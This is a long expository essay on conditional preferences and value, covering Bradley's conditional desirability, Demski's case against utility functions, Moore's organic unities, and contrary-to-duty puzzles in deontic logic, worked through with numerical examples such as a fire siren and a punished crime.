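"She wants the siren to sound if there is a fire" usually means that she prefers a fire with a siren to a fire without one. People can also use the sentence to predict what she will want when she learns of a fire, or to say that she hopes the conditional "if there is a fire, the siren will sound" is true.

Suppose she wakes up, smells smoke and realises that the house is on fire. She may not want the siren at all, because she wanted it for fires that happen while she is asleep, and in learning of this fire she has also learned that she is awake. There are other reasons why a conditional preference can fail to predict what someone will want once the condition holds. A man on his way to a party wants a friend to keep his car keys if he gets drunk, but he expects that, once drunk, he will want them back.

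In *Conditional desirability* (1999), Richard Bradley distinguishes an agent's conditional attitude from a disposition to acquire a new attitude on learning that the condition holds. He takes the conditional attitude to be the part of her present attitude that comes from considering the possibility that the condition holds. It matches the attitude she would have after learning the condition if she learns only that, revises her probabilities accordingly and keeps the same utilities for complete outcomes.

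Wanting a conditional to be true is different again. In elementary logic, "if there is a fire, the siren sounds" is false only when there is a fire and no siren. Someone can want it to be true in this sense and still prefer silence during a fire. Suppose she values a quiet night at 10, a false alarm at 8, a silent fire at 1 and a fire with a siren at 0, and thinks all four equally likely. The average is 4.75. Learning that the conditional is true rules out the silent fire and raises the average to 6. She welcomes the news because it makes a fire less likely, even though she prefers no siren whether or not there is a fire.

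The logician's conditional is also true on every night without a fire, which makes the wish too easy to fulfil. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) describes an alternative from Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley (not Richard Bradley), who treat a desire as relating a person to two propositions, its object and its condition. If the condition doesn't hold, the desire is cancelled, neither satisfied nor frustrated. For example, a man might want an ice cream later if he still feels like one. If he no longer does, he isn't disappointed when he goes without. Likewise, a night without a fire cancels the woman's desire for a siren if there is a fire.

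### Putting numbers on a conditional desire

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, measures how desirable one thing is given another. For the siren given a fire, his formula is

V(siren | fire) = V(fire and siren) - V(fire) + V(T),

where V is desirability and T is a tautology, such as "there is a fire or there isn't". Bradley sets V(T) to zero, because learning a tautology is no news. We would have to subtract about 9.3 from all the woman's numbers to follow him, but that subtraction cancels out in the first two terms, so we can use her original numbers and drop the last term. Her ten nights with a fire are worth 2.7 on average, and her hundred nights without one are worth 9.98.

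| | Given a fire | Given no fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Siren** | 3 - 2.7 = 0.3 | 8 - 9.98 = -1.98 |
| **No siren** | 0 - 2.7 = -2.7 | 10 - 9.98 = 0.02 |

The siren still adds 3 in the first column and subtracts 2 in the second. But the 0.3 is small because it measures how much better a fire with a siren is than the fire she would expect. Nine in ten of her fires set off the siren, so she already expects it.

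Bradley also gives a value to the conditional "if there is a fire, the siren will sound", which is the conditional desirability multiplied by the probability of the condition, or 0.3 × 1/11, about 0.03. The value of "if there is a fire, the siren won't sound" is -2.7 × 1/11, about -0.25. If an electrician tells her that the siren will sound in a fire, this is mildly good news, while hearing that it won't would be bad news, with a value nine times as far from zero. Both values move toward zero as fires become less likely, but her preference for the siren sounding in a fire doesn't weaken.

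An act in Savage's theory is in effect a list of such conditionals, one for each state of the world. To value an alarm that sounds exactly when there is a fire, we add the values of "if there is a fire, the siren will sound" and "if there isn't, it won't". The total, about 0.045, is how much better this alarm would be than the one she has. Bradley uses this to show that Savage's theory and Jeffrey's apply to different kinds of prospect and can be parts of one theory.

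For this Bradley needs a different conditional from the one in elementary logic. He takes the probability of "if there is a fire, the siren will sound" to be the probability of a siren given a fire, which is 0.9. The conditional of elementary logic is true on 109 of the 110 nights, so its probability is about 0.99. David Lewis and others proved that probabilities of conditionals can't generally equal conditional probabilities if conditionals obey the usual logic of propositions. Bradley thinks the equation fits how people reason with conditionals, so he keeps it and questions the logic instead.

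Conditionals about what would have happened can be good or bad news too. After a quiet night, the woman might be upset to discover that the alarm was broken and would have stayed silent in a fire. Stefánsson (2016) argues in *Desirability of Conditionals* that we can't reduce the desirability of a counterfactual conditional to that of factual propositions. If the woman is upset only because the alarm may still be broken tonight, her case doesn't support this claim. If she minds having been in danger last night, she can value two quiet nights differently, and her four outcomes leave out something she cares about.

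A simpler measure of conditional desirability leaves out the subtraction, so a siren given a fire is worth 3 and silence given a fire is worth 0. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, describes an argument for Bradley's version. If two independent things are each worth $5 to you, and you suppose that you already have one, you should pay $5 for the other, not $10. But if we ask how happy you would be to learn that you had both, the value of the first still counts. Schwarz concludes that the measures differ only in where they put zero, like Celsius and Kelvin. This seems right for the siren, which is worth 3 more than silence on both measures (3 against 0, and 0.3 against -2.7).

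The choice of zero can still matter to an argument that moves between scales. David Lewis argued in 1988 that a rational person's desire for something can't always equal her degree of belief that it is good. He assumed that learning a proposition is true doesn't change how desirable it is to her. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* objects that in Jeffrey's theory, a proposition's desirability approaches that of a tautology as she becomes certain of it. If the zero stays at the tautology, even a fire stops being bad news once she is sure of it. The paper still rejects the simplest version of the thesis Lewis attacked, but on other grounds.

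### Whether worlds or propositions come first

So far, we have started with utilities for the four nights and used them to calculate desirabilities. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that a theory of rational agents needn't start there. He criticizes a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, an agent's utility function assigns a number to each world, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

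Demski prefers a version of Jeffrey's theory that the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped to develop. In it, the agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities directly to events, such as "the siren sounds". These must satisfy the averaging formula, but the desirabilities don't have to be derived from utilities of complete worlds. There may be no complete worlds, because the agent can always add detail to any possibility she imagines. She can also care about sirens and houses without first working out how they are made of particles.

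His main example is a button that you can press on any day. Your utility is 10 if you ever press it and -10 if you never do. A computer that reads the complete history of a world can stop when it finds a day on which you press the button, but if you never press it, it will search forever, so no program can calculate this utility function for every world. An agent who only needs the expected value can calculate it as 20q - 10, where q is the probability that she will ever press the button. She lowers q each day that she doesn't press it.

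In a long review published with the post, the reviewer accepts that agents should be able to care about familiar things without knowing physics, but finds Demski's solution incomplete because he still has to explain what language the agent uses to describe events and how observations change the desirability of those events. The reviewer also doubts that we need utility functions that no computer can calculate, and offers a case in which Demski's method fails too. In this case, someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed if and when the program stops. No program can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed, although we can calculate the probability of a press by any given day.

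Another reader suggested using only two worlds, one in which the button is eventually pressed and one in which it never is. Demski answered that an agent observes one day at a time, so its possibilities should distinguish days. A third reader thought the usual theory was closer to how people think, since they imagine what an action might lead to and ask how good that would be. Demski replied that imagining outcomes complete in every respect that matters is very demanding, whereas Jeffrey's theory lets an agent divide an event only as finely as it needs to. He also conceded that he had offered an alternative to one view and hadn't made much of a case against utility functions in general.

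For the siren, the two approaches give the same numbers as long as the four nights include everything the woman cares about. If they don't, comparing desirabilities can be misleading. Suppose fires can be small or large, and the siren improves either kind by 3, from 4 to 7 for a small fire and from -2 to 1 for a large one. Nine in ten of the fires that set it off are large, and nine in ten of those that don't are small. The desirability of a fire is then 1.6 with the siren and 3.4 without it. These figures suggest that she wants silence in a fire, although she wants the siren in both kinds of fire. The order reverses because the siren is evidence that the fire is large.

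She can correct this by dividing fires by size. But if no description is ever complete, she can't be certain that another detail wouldn't reverse the order again. This is some reason to keep utilities for complete outcomes, at least as an ideal, when we want to separate a flip in what an agent wants from a change in what she expects. In practice, she only has to consider the details that matter to her.

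### Threats that reveal what they threaten

What an event reveals also matters in arguments about preventing human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, because the future could contain so many people, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. Such calculations usually rely on the expected value of the future as a whole. But if a particular catastrophe is more likely in some kinds of world than in others, preventing it may save a future that is better or worse than average.

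Suppose we don't know whether people are peaceful by nature or will always be prone to war and cruelty. To use invented numbers, say the long-run future is worth 10 if they are peaceful, -10 if they are violent, and 0 if humanity dies out. Extinction is then worse than survival if people are peaceful and better if they are violent, so the preference flips. If the probability that people are peaceful is 0.8, the expected value of survival is 6, compared with 0 for extinction, so survival is better overall.

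Suppose that of 1,000 possible worlds, 800 are peaceful, with futures worth 10, and 200 are violent, with futures worth -10. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind, so preventing an impact saves a future worth 6 on average. Now suppose a world war would destroy humanity in 1 percent of the peaceful worlds and 20 percent of the violent ones. Preventing all these wars would save 8 peaceful worlds and 40 violent ones, whose futures are worth about -6.7 on average.

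In this example, preventing war makes a difference only in worlds that would otherwise have had a war, and most of those are already violent. It doesn't make anyone violent, so a causal decision theorist can accept the calculation, just as she can value an alarm by the nights on which it sounds. A campaign to make people more cooperative is harder to assess, because it might change how violent they are as well as prevent wars. An evidential theorist might also ask whether her decision to join the campaign is evidence about what people are like.

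The conclusion depends heavily on how bad violent futures would be. If they were worth 2 instead of -10, preventing a war would save a future worth about 3.3 on average, less than the 8.4 for an asteroid but still well worth having. On these numbers, saving the worlds that would have ended in war is bad on average only if violent futures are worth less than -2. Even then, the calculation leaves out the people the war itself would kill. One critic expects that it rarely matters which catastrophe we prevent, since agents more often seek what makes them happier, and such broad facts mostly determine how good the long-run future will be. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because we can't infer the value of the futures a particular effort would save from the average value of all possible futures.

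## Whether the bad event stays bad: organic unities and conditional value

A siren during a fire is worth having because it makes escape possible, even though the noise itself is as unpleasant as on any other night. The harder case is a bad event that improves matters without leading to anything good. Moral philosophers disagree about whether such an event is still bad.

Their standard example comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that wickedness and pain are both bad, but that a wicked person's pain can make things less bad than if the person had gone unpunished. If we let a crime stand for wickedness, these numbers fit his claim.

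| | No pain | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| **No crime** | 0 | -2 |
| **Crime** | -10 | -9 |

The pain makes things worse by 2 if there was no crime and better by 1 if there was, so the interaction term is 3. The four outcomes rank in the same order as the four nights with fires and sirens, but the numbers now measure how good each outcome is, not how much some agent wants it.

Moore saw no reason to think that a crime and its punishment could ever be good taken together, and the pair's value in the table, -9, is still far below 0. He also suggested that the pair might be less bad than either evil "taken singly", but in the table it is worse than the pain alone. To be less bad than the pain, the pair would have to be worth more than -2, which requires an interaction term above 10. Anyone who came across an innocent man in pain would then have a reason to wish that the man had committed a crime.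 Moore's practical conclusion, that it can be worth adding a second evil to the first, requires only that the pair be less bad than the crime alone.

He meant this to hold "quite apart from consequences", so we have to suppose that all four outcomes have the same aftermath. Perhaps nobody else ever learns of the crime or the pain, and the criminal will never offend again either way. Otherwise the pain might be worth +1 because it deters other criminals, which would make it, like the siren, a means to something good.

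In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of the book, Moore distinguishes parts from means by imagining different laws of nature. If smoke woke people as reliably as noise does, the woman could have everything she values about the siren without the siren. But a criminal could not suffer the pain he deserves without suffering pain, whatever the laws of nature were.

Moore calls a whole "organic" if its intrinsic value, the value it has in itself, differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His first example is being conscious of a beautiful object, which he thinks has great value even though consciousness by itself and a beautiful object that nobody sees each have little. In the punishment case, the parts add up to -12 and the whole is worth -9.

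This comparison requires a zero that isn't arbitrary. If we add 10 to every number in the table, the crime and the pain are worth 0 and 8 on their own, and the two together are worth 1. The whole is now worth less than the sum of its parts, although the interaction term is still 3. A utility scale derived from lotteries does not fix the zero, so Moore needs a further fact about which outcomes are neither good nor bad.

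### Two readings of the same numbers

On the *holistic* reading, which is Moore's own, the pain is worth -2 whether or not there has been a crime, and the combination of crime and pain adds 3. Moore insists that a part has "exactly the same value" inside a whole as outside it. He says that inferring that something is valuable because it belongs to a valuable whole would be like inferring that each of two stones is two.

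On the *conditional* reading, the pain itself changes value, from -2 if there has been no crime to +1 if there has. The combination of crime and pain adds no further value. According to Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013), Kant took a similar view of happiness, which he thought was good in itself only when the happy person had a good will.

| | Crime | Pain | Combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
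| **Holistic reading** | -10 | -2 | +3 | -9 |
| **Conditional reading** | -10 | +1 | 0 | -9 |

The two readings also give the same values to the other three outcomes, since none of them contains both a crime and pain. The readings would match for any other four values too, because whatever the holistic reading adds for the combination, the conditional reading can add to the value of the pain instead. So we can't tell which reading is right from any ranking of the outcomes, or of lotteries over them.

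The conditional reading conflicts with Moore's view that the value a thing has in itself depends only on its intrinsic properties, those it has regardless of its relations to other things. A pain can feel exactly the same to an innocent person as to a guilty one, so on his view it would be equally bad in itself in both cases. Philosophers who reject this view often speak of *final* value, the value something has for its own sake, and leave open what it depends on. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen list Christine Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill among those who think some final values are not intrinsic.

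### Regret and explanation

The readings might differ on how we ought to feel about the pain. Many philosophers hold that if something is good for its own sake, it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and if it is bad, it is fitting to be against it. Suppose a judge is sure that a criminal's sentence is right. On the holistic reading, she should still regret the criminal's pain, because it is as bad as anyone else's. On the conditional reading, she should regret the crime but has nothing to regret in the pain.

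Jonas Olson thinks the link between value and attitudes favours the conditional reading. One of his objections to the alternative is that it leads to "evaluative schizophrenia", since we would seem to have to be both for and against the same thing. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, also argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context, but he appeals to a link between values and reasons. If the criminal's pain gives the judge no reason to avoid it, there seems little point in calling it bad.

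The complaint about divided attitudes isn't very persuasive in the case of punishment. People often approve of a prison sentence and are also sorry about the years the prisoner will lose, and a judge who felt no regret might seem callous. Others think a torturer's pain is nothing to be sorry about, and the conditional reading describes their view better. Whether someone feels regret may therefore be a good guide to which view they hold, but it can't establish that the view is correct unless we already know which feelings are fitting.

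The readings also differ in how they explain Moore's warning that punishment may not improve things if the pain is too intense. The holistic reading explains this immediately. If the combination adds 3, a pain of -5 brings the total to -12, which is worse than leaving the crime unpunished. On the conditional reading, the pain has to be good up to some point and bad beyond it, perhaps because pain beyond that point is no longer deserved. But someone may think that a terrible crime deserves terrible pain and still think that justice does not make up for the pain. The holistic reading expresses this view more naturally.

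### The argument for organic unities

We can set out Moore's case as an argument with four premises:

- With consequences held fixed, the crime and the pain together are less bad than the crime alone.
- Taken by itself, the pain is bad.
- Neither the crime nor the pain changes in value when they occur together.
- Nothing else in the whole has a value that we need to count.

If the last three premises are true, adding the pain to the crime lowers the sum of the values of the parts. But according to the first premise, it raises the value of the whole. So the value of the whole can't be the sum of the values of its parts. This conclusion doesn't follow on the conditional reading, because the pain doesn't keep its value.

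Someone who thinks that suffering is bad whoever suffers will instead deny that the pain improves anything, and put the punished crime at -12. She could add that the opposite intuition comes from real punishments, which often deter people, and that we can't easily ignore this effect. Heathwood describes a similar reply to another alleged organic unity. Some philosophers think that a life whose days get better is worth more than one whose days get worse, even if the days add up to the same total. Their critics answer that improvement usually has good effects, and that the intuition may reflect only those effects.

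*Organic Unities and Conditionalism About Final Value* (Carlson 2020) describes a version of the punishment case, constructed by the philosopher Sven Danielsson, that doesn't rely on retribution. Suppose that Alf will suffer in any case, and that either he or Beth has committed a crime. The two possible crimes are equally bad, and Alf's pain, considered by itself, is equally bad whoever committed the crime, so the parts have the same total value either way. Even people who see no value in making criminals suffer can agree that it is worse to punish Alf if the crime was Beth's. They might value Alf's crime and Alf's pain together at -11, and Beth's crime and Alf's pain together at -12. An unpunished crime is worth -10, so the pain makes things worse in both cases and the preference against it doesn't flip. But since the two wholes differ in value and their parts have the same total, at least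 one whole must differ in value from the sum of its parts.

### Taking the pain by itself

To find out what has intrinsic value, Moore asks us to imagine a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and consider whether its existence would be good. He intends the test to stop us from confusing what is good with what we need to get it. If we imagine a world that contains only money, for example, we see that money is worth nothing in itself.

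Taken literally, the test is impossible to carry out, since a pain can't exist without somebody who feels it. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, prefers a version from Noah Lemos, in which we consider the pain as such and ignore everything connected with it. This resembles Weirich's requirement that we call an attribute separable only if an agent can rank the attribute's values in isolation.

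The -2 in the table is the value of an outcome in which an innocent person suffers, so it doesn't come from a test of this kind. If pain is worse when it is undeserved, some of the -2 is due to his innocence. To evaluate the pain in isolation, we would have to ignore whether the sufferer was innocent or guilty, and it isn't obvious that we could then give it a value.

Zimmerman develops this doubt with the example of *Schadenfreude*, or pleasure in another's misfortune. Suppose John is pleased that Mary is in pain. Most people think his pleasure makes things worse. Moore agreed, and thought that a villain's delight in his hatred may even add to its vileness. Yet pleasure seems good, so if values add up, John's pleasure should make things slightly better.

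John's being pleased at Mary's pain might be an organic unity. Suppose the whole is worth -10, and the part that consists simply in his being pleased is worth +5. The combination must then contribute -15. We can't assign the -15 to Mary's pain, because John's pleasure would be just as malicious if he were mistaken and Mary weren't in pain. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm would say that the whole has *defeated* the goodness of the pleasure. Defeat is different from outweighing, in which a good thing and a bad thing both keep their values and the larger one decides the total, as when a party is worth the headache.

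Zimmerman replies that we should never have given the pleasure a value of +5. "John is pleased" is true of a man enjoying his lunch and of a man enjoying someone's agony, so it leaves out what we need to evaluate his state. Zimmerman concludes that the state of John's being pleased has no final value, not even zero, and calls such states *evaluatively inadequate*. Only the fuller state, being pleased at Mary's pain, has a value, so the whole has no good part to defeat. In support, he says he thinks there is nothing to celebrate when someone gloats, and that the fitting response to the bare fact that John is pleased is to reserve judgement.

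This creates a problem of double counting. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting down and smoking a cigar. That state is also worth -10, but it contains two smaller states worth -10 each, John being pleased at her pain while sitting down and John being pleased at her pain, which add up to -20. Zimmerman therefore adds up only *basic* values. A state has basic value if it has a value and none of its parts does. Perrine argues in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value* that this account is inconsistent given one plausible assumption about value, and offers an alternative. *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value* (2023) makes a further proposal.

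Even if Zimmerman is right about gloating, his reply is less attractive for punishment. We would have to say that a person's pain is neither good nor bad until we know whether he deserves it. Many people who would hesitate to call it good that John is pleased would readily call it bad that John is in agony. Moore thought that intense pain is a great evil on its own, whereas pleasure on its own is at most a slight good.

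### A missing part

The remaining premise is that we have counted all the parts. A critic could deny this by adding "a wrongdoer gets what he deserves" as another part, with a value of 3. The value of the punished crime is then an ordinary sum, -10 - 2 + 3 = -9. Oddie redescribed the parts in a similar way to express Kant's view of virtue and happiness as a sum.

W. D. Ross, who believed in organic unities, objected in advance. He accepted that a whole may owe some of its value to the way its elements go together, but denied that their going together is another element. Zimmerman finds this convincing for physical objects, since the arrangement of a table's legs is not a further piece of the table. He is less sure about states and events. If the parts of a situation are facts, it is hard to see why "he suffered for what he did" shouldn't be one of them.

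Heathwood notes that Chisholm applied organic unities to the problem of evil, the question of why an all-powerful and benevolent God would allow anything bad. Such a God could produce any effect without its usual cause, but not a whole without its parts. If something bad is part of a whole that is better for containing it, he might have reason to allow it. Punishment doesn't help this defence much, because a world with neither the crime nor the pain of punishment is better than one with both. For the defence to work, the whole must be better than anything God could have had without the evil in it.

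### Parts that can exist on their own

The philosopher Campbell Brown argues that in many of these cases it makes no practical difference whether value is additive. He treats the parts of a situation as propositions, and counts one proposition as part of another if it follows from the other and is less specific. "There was a crime and he suffered" therefore has "there was a crime" and "he suffered" as parts. Each of these has "there was a crime or he suffered" as a part, so if we add the value of the crime to the value of the suffering, we count that shared part twice.

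To avoid this, we can divide each outcome into parts that don't overlap. Each of the smallest parts rules out one of the four outcomes and leaves the rest open. An outcome's value is then the sum of the scores for ruling out the other three.

| Outcome | Score for ruling it out | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | -7 | -5 + 3 + 2 = 0 |
| **Pain alone** | -5 | -7 + 3 + 2 = -2 |
| **Crime alone** | 3 | -7 - 5 + 2 = -10 |
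| **Both** | 2 | -7 - 5 + 3 = -9 |

To find the scores, we divide the total value of the four outcomes, -21, by 3 and subtract each outcome's value from the result. With any number of outcomes, we divide by one less than that number. A solution always exists, so additivity in this sense never conflicts with anyone's values for complete outcomes, even when a preference flips.

The scores don't explain why punishment improves things, because we worked them out from the answers. Brown accepts this. He asks only whether the values of wholes can equal sums, not whether the parts explain the wholes. He finds the explanatory claim very implausible for propositions, since the smallest parts are the least informative.

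He then argues that only the values of complete outcomes matter to our decisions. Suppose the judge isn't sure that the accused is guilty. With consequences still held fixed, punishing him adds 1 if he is guilty and subtracts 2 if he isn't. By the same calculation as for switching on the siren, she should punish him only if she thinks the probability of guilt is above two thirds. She needs that probability and the differences between the four outcomes, but no separate value for "he suffers". The desirability of that proposition, in Jeffrey's sense, isn't an intrinsic value, because it depends on how likely she thinks he is to be guilty.

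Brown calls an object *incomplete* if it can exist only as part of something else. For example, nothing can be red without being scarlet, crimson or some other shade, and nobody can suffer without being either guilty or innocent of the crime. A bicycle pedal is complete because it can exist without a bicycle, and so is a quarter of a painting. A painter who likes only one corner of her picture can cut it out and hang it, and then the corner's value by itself matters. Additivity is a substantial claim about paintings, but it is doubtful because two dull halves may make a striking contrast. Brown concludes that additivity is significant only when at least some parts could exist on their own.

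This makes Moore's principle much less important for deciding whom to punish, but it doesn't settle whether the judge should regret the pain, because her regret concerns only part of the outcome. Brown sets such questions aside and limits his claim to practical decisions.

### Can conditional values be added?

Organic unities also seem to prevent us from measuring value as we measure length. If one plank is longer than another, it stays longer when we add the same length to both. Carlson calls this condition *monotonicity*, and additive measurement requires it, just as additive utility requires separability. Moore's punishment case seems to violate it, because the absence of pain is better than pain, but adding a crime to both reverses the ranking.

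Conditional value can restore the condition. If the pain is worth +1 once there has been a crime, then pain is better than no pain in that situation, and the crime with the pain is better than the crime without it. The order of the parts changes together with the order of the wholes. The value of each whole can then be the sum of the values its parts have within it, so a crime worth -10 and pain worth +1 add up to -9. Some philosophers have counted this as an advantage of the conditional reading.

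Carlson doubts that monotonicity can always be saved by letting a part's value depend on what it is combined with. In an example from Chisholm, contemplating a painting is slightly better than listening to a piece of music. But if you are also going to contemplate a second painting exactly like the first, the music is the better addition, because it brings variety. To preserve monotonicity, we have to say that the music becomes more valuable than the first painting. We could just as well say that the second painting gains value from being combined with the music, or loses value from being combined with its double. The only reason to choose the first description seems to be that it preserves monotonicity.

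In cases of punishment, preserving monotonicity can require a claim that is worse than arbitrary. Suppose Alf and Beth have committed equally bad crimes, and Beth suffers for hers. Beth's crime and her pain make a better whole than Alf's crime and Beth's pain. Since the pain is the same in both, monotonicity requires Beth's crime to be better than Alf's. It is surely more natural to say that the crimes are equally bad, and that Beth's pain is less bad in combination with her own crime.

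A defender of conditional value could say that only things that actually happen have values, which would leave fewer comparisons to get wrong. Carlson replies that it would then be hard to say that someone is better off happy than unhappy at a given moment, because only one of the two can happen. We could compare the person's happiness in one situation with their unhappiness in another, but that would require a scale covering both, and the original difficulty would return. Without such a scale, too few combinations exist in any one situation to show that values add up.

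These difficulties concern the values of parts, but the coin-toss test for interactions still works here because it compares only whole outcomes. An even chance of "both or neither" is worth -4.5, and an even chance of "crime alone or pain alone" is worth -6. Someone who accepts these comparisons can measure how much the combination matters without deciding whether the criminal's pain has become good.

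## From conditional statements to a ranking: second-best duties and preference networks

People who have to act on someone else's preferences seldom get a complete ranking. They get statements, such as "no dogs" or "I'd want the siren if there were a fire", and have to work out which rankings fit them. Logicians who study duties and computer scientists who study preferences have different exact methods for doing this. Given the same three sentences about a dog and a warning sign, the logicians' method allows three rankings, while the computer scientists' method allows only one.

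### Duties that apply after a wrong

The logicians' method grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, in *Trivalent Semantics for Conditional Obligations*, set it out as four statements about a man called Jones:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
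- He doesn't go.

All four statements could easily be true together, but they lead to absurd conclusions in standard deontic logic, the simplest logic of duty. This logic divides outcomes into ideal ones and the rest, and says that something ought to happen if it happens in every ideal outcome. Jones ought to go, so he goes in every ideal outcome. He ought to tell his neighbours if he goes, so in every ideal outcome he tells them as well. But since he isn't going, he also ought not to tell them, so in every ideal outcome he doesn't. No outcome can meet both conditions, so there are no ideal outcomes, and it is trivially true that anything happens in all of them. It follows that Jones both ought and ought not to do any given thing, such as burn down his neighbours' house.

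Moving the word "ought" doesn't help. If we write "if he goes, he ought to tell them", the statement follows merely from Jones staying at home, because in elementary logic a conditional is true whenever its condition is false. "If he goes, he ought to rob them" follows for the same reason. If we instead write "it ought to be that, if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them", the statement follows from his duty to go, but so does "it ought to be that, if he doesn't go, he robs them".

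The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* covers these repairs for a similar puzzle, in which someone breaks a promise and ought to apologise. It also considers allowing duties to conflict, but in the usual systems a single conflict would make everything both obligatory and forbidden. There would also be an odd duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

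J. W. Forrester's 1984 version, the "gentle murder", needs fewer assumptions. A legal system forbids murder but treats a violent murder as a worse crime than a gentle one. Under its rules, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Suppose Smith does murder Jones. Then he ought to murder him gently. He can't do that without murdering him, so he murders Jones in every ideal outcome, which implies that he ought to murder Jones.

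Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, explain why two tempting replies fail. The first is that the original duty has lapsed by the time the second one begins. We could say this about the duty to keep a promise and the duty to apologise for breaking it, but a murder and its gentleness happen at the same moment. The second reply denies that a duty to do one thing implies a duty to do whatever follows from it, but then someone who knows he must not kill couldn't infer that he must not kill by strangling. Prakken and Sergot argue that two grades of outcome are too few, because standard deontic logic treats all imperfect outcomes alike, while "If you kill, kill gently" compares one imperfect outcome with another.

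### The best of what is left

A ranking of outcomes supplies the missing grades. In 1969 Bengt Hansson (not Sven Ove Hansson) proposed a rule that David Lewis later developed. Given Y, X ought to be the case if X holds in all the best outcomes in which Y holds. If there is no condition, the rule applies to the best outcomes overall. Smith ought not to murder Jones, because the best outcomes contain no murder. Given that Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently, because the murder is gentle in the best outcomes that contain one.

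Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, build this ranking from a list of standards. The higher standard is "no murder", and the lower one is "no murder, or a gentle one". Outcomes without a murder meet both, gentle murders meet only the lower one, and violent murders meet neither. All violent murders therefore rank as equally bad. They find the same structure in St Paul's advice that it is good for a man not to touch a woman, but better to marry than to burn.

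The ranking also handles Jones's case. In the best outcome, he tells his neighbours he is coming and goes. The best outcome in which he stays at home is the one where he hasn't told them to expect him. So he ought to tell them, but given that he doesn't go, he ought not to. This conditional duty doesn't become unconditional just because he isn't going. According to Prakken and Sergot, that happens only when nobody can change that fact any more. Once the day of the promised visit has passed, it is too late to keep the promise, so the duty to keep it is gone and the duty to apologise becomes unconditional.

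The rule oddly implies that, given a dog, there ought to be a dog, since every outcome with a dog has a dog in it. Prakken and Sergot consider this harmless as long as we remember that "given" means taking the dog as settled. Égré and colleagues instead explain conditional duties with an ordinary "if" and an ordinary "ought". They treat a conditional like a bet that is off if its condition turns out false, and let "ought" depend on what people know, with the condition temporarily added to that knowledge. All four statements about Jones can then be true together. But on their view Jones has no duty to go once we know he won't, so nobody can accept both that he isn't going and that he ought to go. That is hard to reconcile with the neighbour at the window who says that Jones isn't coming but should be.

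Égré and colleagues' view does better when people have to act without knowing the facts. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is coming. We can block one shaft. All ten live if we block the right one, all ten die if we block the wrong one, and nine live if we block neither. In the best outcomes we block the right shaft, so the Hansson-Lewis rule implies that we ought to block one. Yet if the shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. Égré and colleagues avoid this bad advice by letting the set of acceptable outcomes vary with what we know, but their theory doesn't determine how it should vary. Expected utility theory does determine this, but it needs probabilities and numerical values for the outcomes, whereas the Hansson-Lewis rule needs only a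 ranking.

### No dog, but if a dog, a sign

Prakken and Sergot also discuss a holiday cottage with three rules: there must be no dog; if there is a dog, there must be a warning sign; and if there is no dog, there must be no sign.

On the Hansson-Lewis rule, the ban on dogs means that the best outcome has no dog. The best outcome without a dog has no sign, so having neither is best overall. The best outcome with a dog has a sign, so a dog with a sign is better than a dog alone. A sign without a dog is worse than having neither, but the rules don't determine how it compares with either outcome with a dog, so three rankings fit, leaving ties aside.

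| Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Sign alone | Dog with sign | Dog alone |
| Neither | Dog with sign | Sign alone | Dog alone |
| Neither | Dog with sign | Dog alone | Sign alone |

These have the same order as the three siren rankings with the quiet night at the top, and the unplaced outcome corresponds to the false alarm. If nobody can remove the sign from the gate, there should be no dog under the top ranking. Under the other two, there should be a dog, so a tenant without one would have to get one. Most readers will assume the top ranking, based on what they know about dogs rather than on the rules.

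Prakken and Sergot also doubt that the two conditional rules have the same form. The duty to put up a sign applies only within the imperfect situation of having a dog. "If there is no dog, there must be no sign" looks more like an ordinary conditional. A tenant who has no dog must not have a sign, whether or not he could still get a dog. Under the Hansson-Lewis rule, we can't infer this duty from the fact that he has no dog, so Prakken and Sergot would write the sentence with a different "if".

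### Other rules, and exceptions

Prakken and Sergot mainly object that the Hansson-Lewis rule puts too few constraints on imperfect outcomes. Suppose the cottage rules are no dog, no sign, and a sign if there is a dog, and that the authorities allow no exceptions. All three rankings in the table satisfy these rules, so the rules are consistent on the Hansson-Lewis account. Prakken and Sergot find them contradictory on a natural reading, because a tenant who has broken the ban on dogs is still subject to the ban on signs. Similarly, someone who skips a neighbour's party still has to pay his taxes, but the Hansson-Lewis rule does not guarantee that he pays them in the best outcomes where he skips the party.

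Guaranteeing that duties carry over to new circumstances is surprisingly hard. Suppose a duty carries over to any circumstances in which it can still be fulfilled, unless breaking it is enough to bring those circumstances about. Take a ban on dogs and a separate ban on smoking, and consider the circumstance that the tenant breaks exactly one of them. He could still obey either ban, and breaking either isn't enough to bring the circumstance about, because he might break both. So both bans carry over, and given that he breaks exactly one, he ought to obey both, which is impossible. Prakken and Sergot prove that no principle of this form can hold in a Hansson-Lewis system that has two independent duties.

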